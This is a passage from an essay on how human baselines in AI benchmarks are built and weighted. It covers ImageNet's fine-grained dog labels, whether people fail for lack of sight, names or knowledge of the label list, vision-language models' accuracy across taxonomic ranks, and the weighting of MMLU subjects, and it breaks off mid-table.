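Averaging the severity of mistakes over the mistakes alone can also mislead, because it rewards extra near misses, as Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) point out in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*. Suppose one labeller makes ten mistakes on 100 pictures, each with a severity of 6. Another makes the same ten and also mistakes one dog breed for another in ten more pictures, each time with a severity of 1. The second labeller's average severity is 3.5 instead of 6, despite the extra mistakes. Averaged over all 100 pictures, the first labeller scores 0.6 and the second 0.7, which correctly ranks the second as worse. In a comparison with a model, averaging over mistakes alone would make a person who often confuses breeds look better than they should.

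### When a model leads everywhere

If a model is more accurate than a person in every category, every term in the weighted sum is negative, and no choice of weights can put the person ahead. Greedy Soup was close to this against Human E, since it led on organisms and trailed by only about one picture on objects. A model that got two more object pictures right than Greedy Soup did would lead E in both categories, and there would be no break-even share.

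However, whether one side leads in "every category" depends on how finely the categories are divided. A model can lead on objects as a whole while a person leads on restaurants or spotlights, and a test made up of restaurants and spotlights would then favour the person. The sample of 1,000 that E labelled has only one picture per class, so E is bound to be ahead in some classes by luck. Anyone who picked those classes afterwards could produce a meaningless human lead. A reversal is informative only if the groups are large enough to measure and their weights are justified by something other than the result.

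Merging fine labels into broad ones can reverse a model's lead even when reweighting can't, because merging changes the accuracies themselves. Suppose a model names the right breed for 90% of dogs and mistakes the other 10% for rugs, while a person names the right breed for 80% but always sees that the animal is a dog. The person could trail the model on every breed, and then no weighting of the breeds would put the person ahead. But if the question is whether the picture shows a dog, the person is right every time and the model is right 90% of the time. A model's lead on all the fine classes therefore doesn't guarantee a lead on the broad ones, so researchers have to score the broad ones separately.

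## Whether the human score measures ability or knowledge of the labels

The break-even calculations took each person's accuracy as given. But accuracy shows only how often someone chose the right label, and a person who mislabels a photograph of an Eskimo dog may have failed in any of three ways:

- They can't see what distinguishes an Eskimo dog from a Siberian husky.
- They can see that the two dogs are of different kinds, but don't know the name of this one.
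- They know that it is an Eskimo dog, but don't know that "Eskimo dog" is on the list, so they pick another label.

A person may mislabel a dog because they can't see the difference between two breeds, don't know the breed's name, or don't know the test's list of labels. Only failing to see the difference suggests that a program can see something people can't. Not knowing the name fairly counts against the person's ability to identify dogs, but not against their eyesight. Not knowing the list spoils almost any comparison, because it shows only that the person hadn't learned the test.

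Karpathy attributed 18 of his 76 mistakes to not knowing that a class was on the list. If he had got those pictures right, his top-5 error would have been 3.9% instead of 5.1%. The networks that Kaiming He and colleagues presented as better than human in 2015, with an error of 4.94%, would then have done worse than Karpathy.

Not knowing the names of classes probably mattered less on ImageNet, because Karpathy and the labellers in the study by Shankar and colleagues could look at example pictures of every class. Someone with those pictures can match a dog to its breed without having heard of the breed. The labellers' mistakes on dogs were therefore probably failures to notice the differences between breeds, which makes them better evidence about recognition than mistakes by someone who hadn't seen the pictures.

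### A test that would separate the causes

A small experiment could measure each cause directly. Suppose it uses ten breeds that look alike, with photographs of many different dogs of each breed, so that nobody can succeed by recognising an individual animal. Participants do four tasks, each with new photographs:

1. **Free naming.** They write the most specific name they can. This comes first because the later tasks could teach them names.
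2. **Full list.** They choose from the benchmark's 1,000 labels, without example pictures.
3. **Matching.** They see a dog beside ten groups of reference pictures, one group per breed and without names, and choose the group it belongs to.
4. **Same or different.** They see two dogs and judge whether they are of the same breed.

The pattern of results for a breed would point to the cause:

| Matching | Free naming | Full list | Likely cause |
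|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | Poor | Can't see the difference |
| Good | Poor | Poor | Doesn't know the name |
| Good | Good | Poor | Doesn't know that the name is on the list |

The same-or-different task helps explain poor matching or naming. People may notice that one dog has a darker face than another without knowing whether this is typical of the breed or just of that dog. The reference pictures help them work this out. Someone who does badly on same-or-different but well on matching can see the relevant features and only needed to learn which ones distinguish the breeds.

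The scores need a correction for guessing, since a guess is right half the time on same-or-different and a tenth of the time on matching. If someone knows the answer for a share s of the items and guesses among k options on the rest, their score is p = s + (1 − s)/k, so

s = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

A score of 95% on same-or-different and a score of 91% on matching therefore both correspond to knowing 90% of the answers.

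Models would have to do the same tasks. Many current models can compare several pictures and answer in words. For a network that can't, researchers can compare its internal representations of the pictures. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) uses this method for a task that involves picking the odd one out of three objects. If a model led people by 25 points on the full list but by only 2 points on matching, most of its lead would come from knowing the labels.

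### Performance and competence

Developmental psychologists face a similar problem when they study infants. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends that AI researchers borrow their solution, which is to distinguish what someone or something knows (competence) from what they do when tested (performance). The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction. A native speaker who says "swimmed" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface. They may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well.

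Firestone therefore advises researchers to give machines the limits that people have, give people the limits that machines have, or, where neither makes sense, give each a version of the task that suits it.

An example of the first is an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues on pictures altered to fool image networks. People usually can't see such alterations, which had seemed to show that networks process pictures completely differently from people. Elsayed and colleagues passed the pictures through a simulated human retina before giving them to the networks. To make these networks label a cat as a dog, the alterations had to add visible dog-like features, and people who saw the pictures briefly also took the cat for a dog.

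Zhou and Firestone did the reverse and limited people to a machine's labels. Some networks confidently label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". A person would describe such a pattern as bars on a swirling background, but the networks have to choose one of their labels. When people also had to choose from a few of those labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance.

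In that experiment, the fixed list made the networks look strange. On ImageNet, the same kind of list puts people at a disadvantage, because a network is trained on exactly those 1,000 labels. Giving both sides the same list therefore doesn't limit them equally. To do that, a test could let both answer freely or use a list short enough for a person to take in at a glance.

Free answers can also understate what models know. Liu, Roy and colleagues (2024) found in *Democratizing Fine-Grained Visual Recognition with Large Language Models* that language models asked for a single name tend to give a general one, such as "gull", so the researchers ask for several. A model that answers "gull" may know the species, just as a person who says "dog" may know the breed.

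The distinction between performance and competence doesn't excuse every human failure. Although unfamiliarity with the list of labels limits only performance, a person who doesn't know a category's name has a gap in competence. Firestone gives the example of an English speaker who doesn't understand Mandarin because they lack the knowledge. Similarly, someone who has never heard of an Eskimo dog lacks part of what it takes to identify dogs, even if they see the dog perfectly well.

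Some differences also remain after researchers remove the obvious handicaps. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all of them did little better than guessing. People needed six examples to learn one such problem, while the best network learned nothing useful from a million. Those networks date from 2018 or earlier, but they show a risk in the four-task test above. A network that is bad at judging sameness could fail the same-or-different task even if it can tell the breeds apart.

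### Comparisons with everyday categories

Another way to avoid the label problem is to use only categories that everyone knows. In *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior of Humans*, Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018) used 24 basic-level objects, such as a bear, a fork and a truck, and no names. They made 100 pictures of each object by placing a computer model of it, at a random angle and size, on an unrelated background. People saw a picture for a tenth of a second, then two plain pictures of different objects, and clicked on the object they had just seen.

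This allowed the researchers to test monkeys as well. Five macaques did the task on tablets in their home cages for drops of juice and completed 836,117 trials in about three months. The human participants, 1,472 Mechanical Turk workers, completed 927,296 trials. The researchers gave the same pictures to six well-known image networks, after retraining each network's last layer to choose among the 24 objects.

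The study mainly tested whether the same things are difficult for people, monkeys and networks, not which of them scores highest. The table gives correlations with the pooled results of the 1,472 people, corrected for noise so that a perfect match would score 1. Inception-v3 was the most human-like network.

| Compared with the pooled people | Which objects are hard | Which pictures of the same object are hard |
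|---|---|---|
| Five other people | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Five monkeys | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.89 | 0.62 |

The network had difficulty with much the same objects as people did, but the monkeys matched people more closely on which pictures were difficult. The monkeys' results also show that an animal can recognise these objects and make human-like mistakes without knowing the objects' names. Researchers could use the same format with dog breeds instead of 24 everyday objects, which would amount to the matching task above.

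Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) ran a larger comparison of accuracy in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They translated the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes into 16 basic categories, such as "chair", "dog" and "airplane". People nearly always recognise such things in clear photographs, so the researchers used 17 sets of harder pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added blur or noise. Ninety people completed 85,120 trials, typically seeing each picture for 200 milliseconds. The best of the 52 models matched or beat them on most of the sets.

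Nobody in this study had to identify a breed, so people not knowing breed names can't explain the models' lead. But the people saw each picture only briefly. Geirhos and colleagues limited the viewing time because most of the networks process a picture in a single pass, while people can keep looking and thinking. The result supports the claim that the best models recognise distorted pictures better than people do at a glance, but it doesn't show how people would have done with a minute per picture.

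The models also made different mistakes from people. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two observers agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong. If each is right on 95 of 100 pictures, they should agree on 90.5% by chance. If their five mistakes fall on entirely different pictures, they agree on 90%, and κ is about −0.05. If they miss the same five, κ is 1.

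The choice of test pictures affects the comparison more when error consistency is low, meaning that people and the model fail on different pictures. Whoever selects the pictures can then favour either side.

Until recently, models fell well short of people on this measure. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports that Google's image generator Imagen made the most human-like errors of any model up to then on the same 17 sets, but a substantial gap remained. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed part of the data by how difficult people had found each kind of distortion. The models usually beat people on clear or barely distorted pictures, while people often did better on strongly blurred ones. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with one another. However, the newest kinds of model in that analysis, such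 as CLIP and BLIP, were several years old.

Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models, including 23 commercial ones, on 80 silhouettes from the same 16 categories. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the ten people they were compared with. Four of those, all commercial and led by Claude Opus 4.6, also matched the level of error consistency between people. The other 30 fell below that level, typically reaching about 78% of it. The estimates are rough because there were so few pictures, and silhouettes are only one kind of difficult picture. Still, the best current models can beat people at a basic-level task that requires no special vocabulary, and some of them make much the same mistakes as people.

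### Choosing the people

Even with everyday categories, somebody has to decide which people to test. The choice determines what a model's higher score can show:

| People tested | What a higher score for the model supports |
|---|---|
| Untrained adults | The model does better than ordinary people would without preparation |
| Trained labellers | The model does better than non-experts who have studied this list |
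| Experts in the field | The model does better than the specialists who do this work |
| A group of experts | The model does better than people can do even when they combine their knowledge |

An app that tells walkers what they have just seen should be compared with an untrained adult, but a system for a hospital or museum that already employs specialists should be compared with specialists. No one is an expert on everything in a list as varied as ImageNet's. A dog-show judge may know nothing about snakes, so an expert baseline would have to combine the judge's answers on dogs with a herpetologist's answers on snakes, and so on.

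Russakovsky and colleagues expected that expert labellers would make far fewer mistakes on fine categories, and that practice with the list would reduce mistakes from overlooking a class. They also suggested combining several people's answers, because their labellers' mistakes did not seem strongly correlated. If five people were each right 95% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority would be wrong on about 0.1% of pictures.

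Shankar and colleagues' later results make such a large gain unlikely, because all five of their labellers missed the same ten pictures. If each had missed 5% of 2,000 pictures independently, the expected number missed by all five would be less than 0.001. Voting can't fill gaps in knowledge that all the voters share, so a group needs members who know different things.

Researchers can also set the human standard too high. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that researchers are sceptical about machine scores but give little thought to how they choose and score the human participants. He warns of "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging animals and machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Someone who responds to every machine success by asking for a better-prepared human makes this mistake, unless the original claim was about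 the best people can do.

### A baseline from descriptions of cars and pets

The study by Liu and colleagues shows how much a "human" score can depend on how it is constructed. They built FineR, in which one model describes the details of a picture and a language model uses the description to suggest specific names. To compare it with laypeople, they showed participants one picture of each of 196 car models and 37 cat and dog breeds. Participants named each as specifically as they could. If they had no idea what it was called, they could describe what they saw, for example as a two-door black BMW sedan.

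This is a sensible way to let people show what they can see even when they don't know the names. But the researchers scored the answers indirectly, by giving each participant's answers to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and having it use them to sort a separate set of test pictures. On cars, the laypeople's answers worked better than every automatic method except FineR. FineR scored 49.2% on cars on one of the two measures, which counted only whether pictures of the same kind ended up together, whatever the group was called.

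The "layperson" score therefore measures both how well people can see and how well CLIP can use their words. A participant who describes a car as black may be right about that picture and still mislead CLIP about every red car of the same model. The "expert" was CLIP given the correct names, and it scored 63.1% on cars by the same measure. A human car expert could have scored much higher or lower. The study is evidence of how useful laypeople's descriptions are to CLIP, but it can't show that FineR recognises cars better than a layperson does.

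The paper reports 30 participants, but one passage says the averages come from 10. Reporting standards aim to prevent this kind of confusion. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) argues that accurate claims about an algorithm's success depend on rigorous comparisons with people on the same task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report the number and background of participants, how researchers recruited them, and any differences between the people's test and the model's. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical.

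That standard's requirements are not specific to chemistry or biology. Under them, researchers would have had to report that the human level networks "surpassed" in 2015 was the score of one doctoral student in computer vision, who had practised on 500 pictures and had 13 examples of each class on the screen. Few readers would have taken that score for the ability of people in general. Developers did not yet fully meet the standard in 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from that spring with the standard and found noticeable differences.

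### When only the answer matters

A good reply to the concern about labels is that models had to learn the names too. Networks trained on ImageNet learned what a Saluki was from labelled pictures, so it seems odd to excuse people for not having done the same. Knowing names is also a large part of expertise. A botanist who could sort every plant correctly but name none of them would be of little use to someone who asked what was growing in their garden. An employer who needs 10,000 photographs labelled by breed may reasonably care only about how many labels are correct, not why the others are wrong.

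I think this reply succeeds for claims about getting a job done.

This argument justifies counting missing names against people, but it is a much weaker defence of counting unfamiliarity with the list, since any sensible employer would give a new labeller the list and some time to learn it. The exception is work where knowing the list is part of the job. A customs clerk who doesn't know which codes exist can't do the work, however well they recognise the goods.

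The reply also doesn't justify the claim that machines see better than people. Someone who matches every Saluki to the right reference pictures has seen what the network has seen, even if they can't name the breed. Many employers would do best to let that person use the program. The position paper *AI evaluation with humans* (2026) argues that researchers should test teams of people and AI instead of asking whether AI can outperform people on its own. The program could supply breed names most people don't know, and the person could catch the program's occasional errors, such as labelling a dog as a rug.

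## Whether finer categories always favour the model

The argument's second premise is that people lose more accuracy than models do when categories are finer than the basic level. This seems to hold for animals on ImageNet. But most of the models in those comparisons had been trained on the same 1,000 classes used in the test, and a model that learned about dogs in some other way may behave differently.

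Testing the premise takes four scores. Let H and M be the person's and the model's accuracy on coarse categories, and h and m their accuracy on fine ones. When the categories get finer, the person's lead changes by

(h − m) − (H − M) = (h − H) − (m − M).

Finer categories usually lower accuracy for both people and models, because the questions are harder. They favour the model only if its accuracy drops by less than the person's. For example, if a person drops from 98% to 70% and a model from 95% to 80%, the person's 3-point lead becomes a 10-point deficit.

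### Learning from a list and learning from captions

A classifier gives a probability to each class on its list. The usual penalty in training, which Wang and Cottrell also used, is −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. If the network splits its probability evenly between "Eskimo dog" and "Siberian husky" for a picture of an Eskimo dog, the penalty is log 2, or about 0.69. The penalty would be the same if the split were between "Eskimo dog" and "container ship". Training therefore pushes the network to separate two breeds as strongly as it pushes it to separate dogs from ships. ImageNet also has about 1,250 training pictures per breed, and few people have seen that many Eskimo dogs and been told the breed each time.

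Vision-language models, which connect pictures with text, learn largely from captions and other descriptions that people wrote, so the names they learn are as broad or narrow as the writers chose. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested how this affects CLIP and similar models, using ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the 820 broader categories above them. For a broad category such as "feline", they compared two methods. One measured how well a picture matched that word, and the other took the best match among all the narrower names, such as "lion" and "leopard". The largest model scored 32.7 out of 100 with the broad names and 74.9 with the narrow ones. The narrow names worked better for 775 of the 820 categories.

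So these models did better with finer names, but their performance dipped for the very narrowest classes. The researchers counted names in a large collection of web captions and found that narrower names were also more common, except for the narrowest. This fits what psychologists found about naming. A fairly narrow name in WordNet's hierarchy is often the everyday word. For example, people seldom write "feline" under a picture of a leopard.

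The same study compared two versions of one model. The version trained on web captions scored 35.8 on the 1,000 classes and 20.1 on the broader categories. The version trained on a larger set of ImageNet labels, which includes many broad categories, scored 26.3 and 38.2. Each version did better than the other at the level its training data covered better, but the two training sets also contained different pictures, so names may not explain the whole difference.

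Like people, general models can also be at a disadvantage when they don't know a test's list of labels. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, GPT-4o was right on 77.6% of pictures when it named the object freely and the researchers matched its answer to the nearest class, and on 81.3% when it was given all 1,000 labels. But Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, did worse with the list, dropping from 76.7% to 71.4%.

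### Scores that fall as categories get finer

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, built a test with about a million questions on 280,000 pictures. On true-or-false questions about its bird pictures, the model InternVL3 scored 99.8% when it had to tell birds from other classes, such as insects. It scored 62.5% when it had to tell a species from others in the same genus, such as a black-footed albatross from a Laysan albatross. Guessing would give 50%, so 62.5% is about what a model would score if it could work out a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest. On multiple-choice questions, its accuracy was 99.8% for classes, 90.8% for genera and 61.2% for species. Yu and colleagues report similar declines for other models, and the models they tested include GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

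*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* asked 18 open models to name the organism in a picture at several biological ranks, without giving them answers to choose from. The table compares their average accuracy with that of BioCLIP-2, a specialist model, and with the score for always giving the most common answer.

| Rank | Average of 18 models (%) | BioCLIP-2 (%) | Most common answer (%) |
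|---|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 72.5 | 92.5 | 50.0 |
| Class | 54.5 | 87.4 | 10.0 |
| Family | 38.2 | 77.5 | 6.0 |
| Genus | 24.7 | 69.1 | 3.5 |
| Scientific name | 12.3 | 54.4 | 0.1 |

The best general model reached 26.9% on scientific names. Increasing model size helped more with coarse ranks. InternVL3 gained 18.7 points on class and 6.5 on scientific names when it went from 8 billion to 38 billion parameters. BioCLIP-2 had the advantages of having trained on the collection that the pictures came from and choosing from a fixed list of names.

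These results show that models lose accuracy too, but not whether people lose more. The biology benchmark has no human scores, and its ranks don't match the levels that psychologists study. Most people would recognise a bird at once without knowing that its phylum is Chordata. An older contest, described in *Overview of ExpertLifeCLEF 2018* (Goëau, Bonnet and Joly, 2025), compared plant experts with programs at identifying species, and the best programs came close to the best experts. A comparison at one level can't show how the gap changes between levels, but it does show that programs don't always have a clear lead over experts on very fine categories.

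The drop also depends heavily on the subject. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL answered 96.7% of multiple-choice questions about dog breeds correctly, but 74.0% of those about bird species. Dog breeds may be easier because people often name the breed when they post a picture of their dog.

Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, provide the clearest evidence that practice matters. They gave models four options per picture, and the wrong options were those that another program scored as most similar to the picture. The table shows accuracy with the narrowest labels, where guessing would give 25%.

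| Model | Animal species (%) | ImageNet's man-made objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP-2, trained on living things | 95.9 | 55.5 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on general web captions | 23.5 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4o | 63.8 | 86.1 |

BioCLIP-2 would score far higher than OpenCLIP on a test of animal species, but lower on a test of objects.

Tan and colleagues also found that models could get the narrow label right and a broader one wrong, for example identifying an animal as an anemone fish but not as a vertebrate. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that models often name the species correctly but miss the ranks above it. These errors do not show that fine categories are easier for models. GPT-4o identified 63.8% of the animal species and got all six levels right for 43.0% of the pictures. When it had the species right, it therefore had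 the other five levels right about two-thirds of the time. If its mistakes at those levels were independent, 92% accuracy at each would produce roughly that result. It could therefore have been more accurate at every broader level than at the species level and still often have made a mistake at one of them.

### What changes when a model practises

A model that fails on some fine categories may still be able to learn them. Yu and colleagues tested this with LLaVA, whose accuracy on true-or-false questions ranged from about 90% for some bird species to about 30% for others. After further training on data in which every species appeared equally often, it did well on all of them. Hardly any of these species appeared in LLaVA's original picture training, so the researchers think its uneven knowledge came from the language model it was built on.

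The wording of captions also matters, since captions that say only "dog" seem to make a model slightly worse at distinguishing breeds. Yu and colleagues measured how well a simple classifier could identify dog breeds from LLaVA's internal representations of pictures. Its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 78.1% after LLaVA learned to connect those representations with text, but only to 80.7% when the text named the breeds.

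Training a model on fine categories can weaken its other skills. After extra training of this kind, a version of InternVL dropped from 27.4% to 13.5% on questions about charts. When the researchers instead mixed the fine categories with general training data from the start, it scored 26.8% on charts and did at least as well on dog breeds. A model can therefore learn fine distinctions without losing much else, but this depends on how its developers include them in training.

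### What models call things

Some vision-language models choose names much as people do when they aren't given options. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) asked Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo to describe the main subject of each of 28,250 pictures in as few words as possible. The pictures came from 565 everyday categories, with 50 in each. The everyday name appeared in 60% of Llama's answers and 52% of Molmo's.

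The researchers then asked each model to name the kind of expert who would know about the object and to answer as that expert. The figures dropped to 54% and 49%. Human experts shift in the same direction, but the models' change was far smaller than the one Tanaka and Taylor found among birdwatchers, who named the species on 74% of trials.

The study is weaker evidence of a preference for basic-level names than these figures suggest. An answer without the expected word could be a narrower name, a broader one, a synonym or a mistake, and the researchers did not separate these. The students in the 1976 experiment used basic-level names 98.6% of the time, far more often than the 52% in this study. The expert instruction also led the models to use part of their 30-token limit to introduce themselves, which left less room for the description and could explain some of the drop.

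*Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (Angheben, Berasi and colleagues, 2026) separated general answers from wrong ones. The researchers showed Qwen2.5-VL pictures of cars and aircraft and asked what was in them. The correct labels were particular models of car or aircraft, and almost 75% of its answers were true but much too general. The researchers then let it answer each question 64 times and kept the best answer, which was often much more specific. They conclude that Qwen2.5-VL has knowledge it doesn't normally use.

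That conclusion is plausible, but with 64 attempts the model could easily have been lucky. Another program that had the correct label picked the best answer, so a model that named a different car each time could eventually name the right one. The model's behaviour after training is better evidence. Angheben and colleagues trained it only on pictures of birds, rewarding it for being as specific as its best attempt at each picture. It became more specific about other subjects too, without making more mistakes. Since it had not practised on those subjects, it must already have known some of the narrower names.

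Free naming understated the models' knowledge in the biology benchmark too. The 18 models gave the right common name 3.9% of the time when naming freely and chose it 64.5% of the time from four options. After correction for guessing, the second figure implies that they recognised about 53% of the names. With a gap this large, a comparison in which people choose from a list while models name freely, or the reverse, would be nearly worthless.

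### Networks that learned everyday names

Training a network on basic-level categories first can slightly improve its accuracy on finer ones. Wang and Cottrell trained a network on their 308 basic-level categories and then on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Its top-5 accuracy on the 1,000 classes was 82.1%, compared with 80.1% for the standard network. Part of this gain came from longer training, since a network that spent the same extra time on the 1,000 classes reached 81.2%. Starting with about 300 random categories also gave 81.2%, so the basic-level categories themselves added about one point.

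*Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (Peterson, Soulos and colleagues, 2018) used the same two sets of labels to study how networks represent pictures internally. In a network trained only on the 1,000 classes, dogs formed several separate clusters. In a network trained on the basic-level categories, they formed one tight cluster, and the pictures as a whole divided into dogs, other natural things and man-made things, although the network had no labels for "natural" or "man-made". Dogs formed their own group because they make up over a tenth of the pictures, so ImageNet's unusual proportions affected even a network that was not trained on breeds.

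The basic-level network also better matched people's judgements of how similar pairs of pictures were. Its representations explained 57% of the variation in those judgements, compared with 38% for the network trained on fine labels. But Peterson and colleagues note that a different network trained only on fine labels had earlier done about as well as their basic-level one, so the labels are not the only influence.

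They then simulated an experiment in which people see a Dalmatian, hear that it is a "dax" and decide what else is a dax. People often include other dogs. The network trained on fine labels hardly included them, while networks that had learned basic-level labels included them much more. A network that practises telling breeds apart may therefore get good at it without treating "dog" as an obvious category, even though almost any child does.

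Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021), in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, trained small networks on 30 basic-level categories such as "dog", on the 10 broader categories containing them, such as "mammal", or on both. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's representations to test it at both levels. The networks trained on only one kind of label each did better than the other at the level they had learned. The one trained on basic-level labels scored 87% on basic-level categories and 90% on the broader ones, while the one trained on broader labels scored 80% and 93%. Learning the broad labels first and the basic-level ones second gave the best recognition of blurred and noisy pictures.

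### How a coarse list can flatter a model

Fine categories can exaggerate a model's lead, but a coarse list is not always fairer, because it makes it easier to be right for the wrong reason. Suppose a test has only the labels "dog" and "cat", and nearly all the dogs are on grass and nearly all the cats are on sofas. A model that had learned only to tell grass from sofas would score very well. If it had to tell 20 dog breeds apart, and all the dogs were on grass, it would do no better than chance.

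Coarse categories also raise the score a model can get without looking at the picture. Half of the pictures in the biology benchmark show chordates, so always answering "Chordata" scores 50% on phylum, and three of the 18 models did worse than that. The models' average dropped from 72.5% on phylum to 54.5% on class, but the drop disappears after adjusting for what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. The models closed 45% of the gap between that score and a perfect one on phylum, and 49% on class.

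A more basic problem is that much of what people see in a photograph has no label on either kind of list. Two people at a table may be looking at the same cup or at each other, and a test that asks only for "person" and "cup" gives full marks to a model that can't tell which. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025) tested this ability directly by asking which of several objects a person in a picture was looking at:

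| Objects to choose from | People (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 94 | 64 | 50 |
| Three | 88 | 46 | 33 |
| Four | 76 | 31 | 25 |

After correction for guessing, accuracy with four objects was about 68% for people and about 8% for GPT-5.2. Newer models may do better, but a list of object names would not have revealed this gap.

*Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) found that models also trailed people on questions about how things move and what people intend. In one case, models gave the wrong final position for a golf ball as seen by a person in the scene. Models can struggle even to count. In the biology benchmark, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the exact count in 41.7% of pictures of groups of 2 to 10 animals, compared with 94.9% on a test with everyday objects. If asked only for the label "beetle", it could have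 earned full marks on many of the pictures where it miscounted the beetles.

A coarse list can therefore support a claim about recognising everyday objects, but not a claim that a model understands a scene as well as a person does. Merging the dog breeds would correct ImageNet's emphasis on dogs, but the test still wouldn't measure any of these missing abilities.

Fine categories favour whichever side has had more training at that level. ImageNet's classifiers were trained on more than a thousand labelled pictures of each breed, while the people they were compared with had at most a few weeks or months of training. A birdwatcher would probably be better than InternVL3 at identifying species of albatross. It is hard to say whether a passer-by would be, because both would do badly and nobody seems to have measured which of them loses more accuracy between "bird" and "Laysan albatross". The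 second premise therefore has to specify what the model was trained on as well as which people it is compared with.

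## Task lists for language models and agents

Tests of language models are lists of questions, and tests of agents are lists of jobs. An agent is a program that lets a model act over many steps, for example by running code or using a website. Someone still has to choose what goes on each list, and the overall score is still a weighted average of the results. The rest of the argument about ImageNet less clearly applies, because that argument started from how people name objects.

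### A basic level for activities

Activities seem to have a basic level too, though a less definite one. Rifkin (1985), in *Evidence of a basic level in event taxonomies*, asked people to name related events and built nine three-level taxonomies from their answers. People then listed attributes for the events at every level. They listed significantly more for the middle level than for the top, but not significantly more for the bottom level than for the middle, much as people had for furniture, chairs and kitchen chairs.

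Morris and Murphy followed this up in 1990 with four experiments modelled on the earlier ones with objects. When people listed the actions in an event, they listed many more at the middle level than at the top, but no more at the bottom than at the middle. Morris and Murphy turned these lists into short stories, and people mostly chose middle-level names for them. People were also fastest at recognising that an action belonged to an event when the event had its middle-level name.

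The exception was an experiment in which people judged how similar pairs of stories were. For objects, the middle level best combines similar members with clear differences between categories, but in this experiment the top level separated the categories of events best. This may be because neighbouring events, such as visits to the dentist and the doctor, share so many steps. Morris and Murphy concluded that events have a basic level, but that it is less sharply defined and less stable than that of objects.

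The specificity of everyday words for activities also varies between cultures. *Specificity at the basic level in event taxonomies* describes Maniq, a language of southern Thailand whose ordinary verbs for eating and drinking are highly specific. Since people in every culture eat and drink, differences in experience alone can't explain this.

These studies concern how people name and describe activities, but agents being tested don't have to name their tasks. A finer list of categories makes ImageNet questions harder because the category name is the answer. Dividing programming into twenty languages in an agent test doesn't make the Python questions any harder. It can change how much programming counts toward the score, but only if the test's makers add questions or give each language its own share.

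Tasks also overlap, unlike dog breeds. Preparing a lecture, for example, can include finding sources, writing and making slides. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, sorted tasks from 43 agent benchmarks by field of work and by skill. They found that 77.1% of the tasks belonged to more than one field and 32.6% needed at least four skills. There is therefore no single level of detail at which a task list becomes too fine.

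In a task list, the closest equivalent to a rare breed is a task that few people ever do, such as answering a bar-exam question or repairing someone else's software. If a list is full of such tasks, a person's score will depend mostly on jobs they never trained for.

### Exams built from academic subjects

MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and others published in 2020, has 14,042 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from practice exams and other free material online. The subjects follow the way schools and professions divide knowledge, so high-school chemistry and college chemistry are separate subjects. The test was meant to measure how broad a language model's knowledge is.

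Workers on Mechanical Turk scored 34.5%. With four options per question, guessing gives 25%, so they knew roughly 13% of the answers. The test's makers estimated that experts would score 89.8%, partly from the results of the best candidates in real exams. That figure combines specialists in many subjects, so no individual could be expected to reach it. A model that scored 70% would be far ahead of the workers and far behind the combined experts, but it would probably beat each of those experts on the test as a whole.

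By the start of 2025, leading models had nearly perfect scores on many tests of this kind, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). The paper introduced a much harder exam that keeps MMLU's broad range of subjects but takes its questions from specialists. *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on improving agents' instructions, describes the exam as 2,500 questions meant to challenge even experts in the field. The subjects range from topology and quantum mechanics to linguistics and political science. The human standard is an answer key written by the specialists, not the score of a group that sat the exam, and hardly anyone could answer more than a few per cent of the questions.

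Each question counts equally, and about two-fifths are mathematics. That share depends on who submitted questions and which ones passed review. It wasn't based on how much mathematics people use, just as the number of dog categories in ImageNet wasn't based on people's needs.

MMLU shows how much the choice between weighting by question and weighting by subject can matter. Its professional law section has 1,534 questions, or 10.9% of the test. If every subject counted equally, law would have a weight of 1/57, or about 1.8%. Suppose a lawyer scores 80% on law and 50% on everything else, while a model scores 60% and 52%:

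| Weighting | Lawyer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Every question equal | 53.3% | 52.9% |
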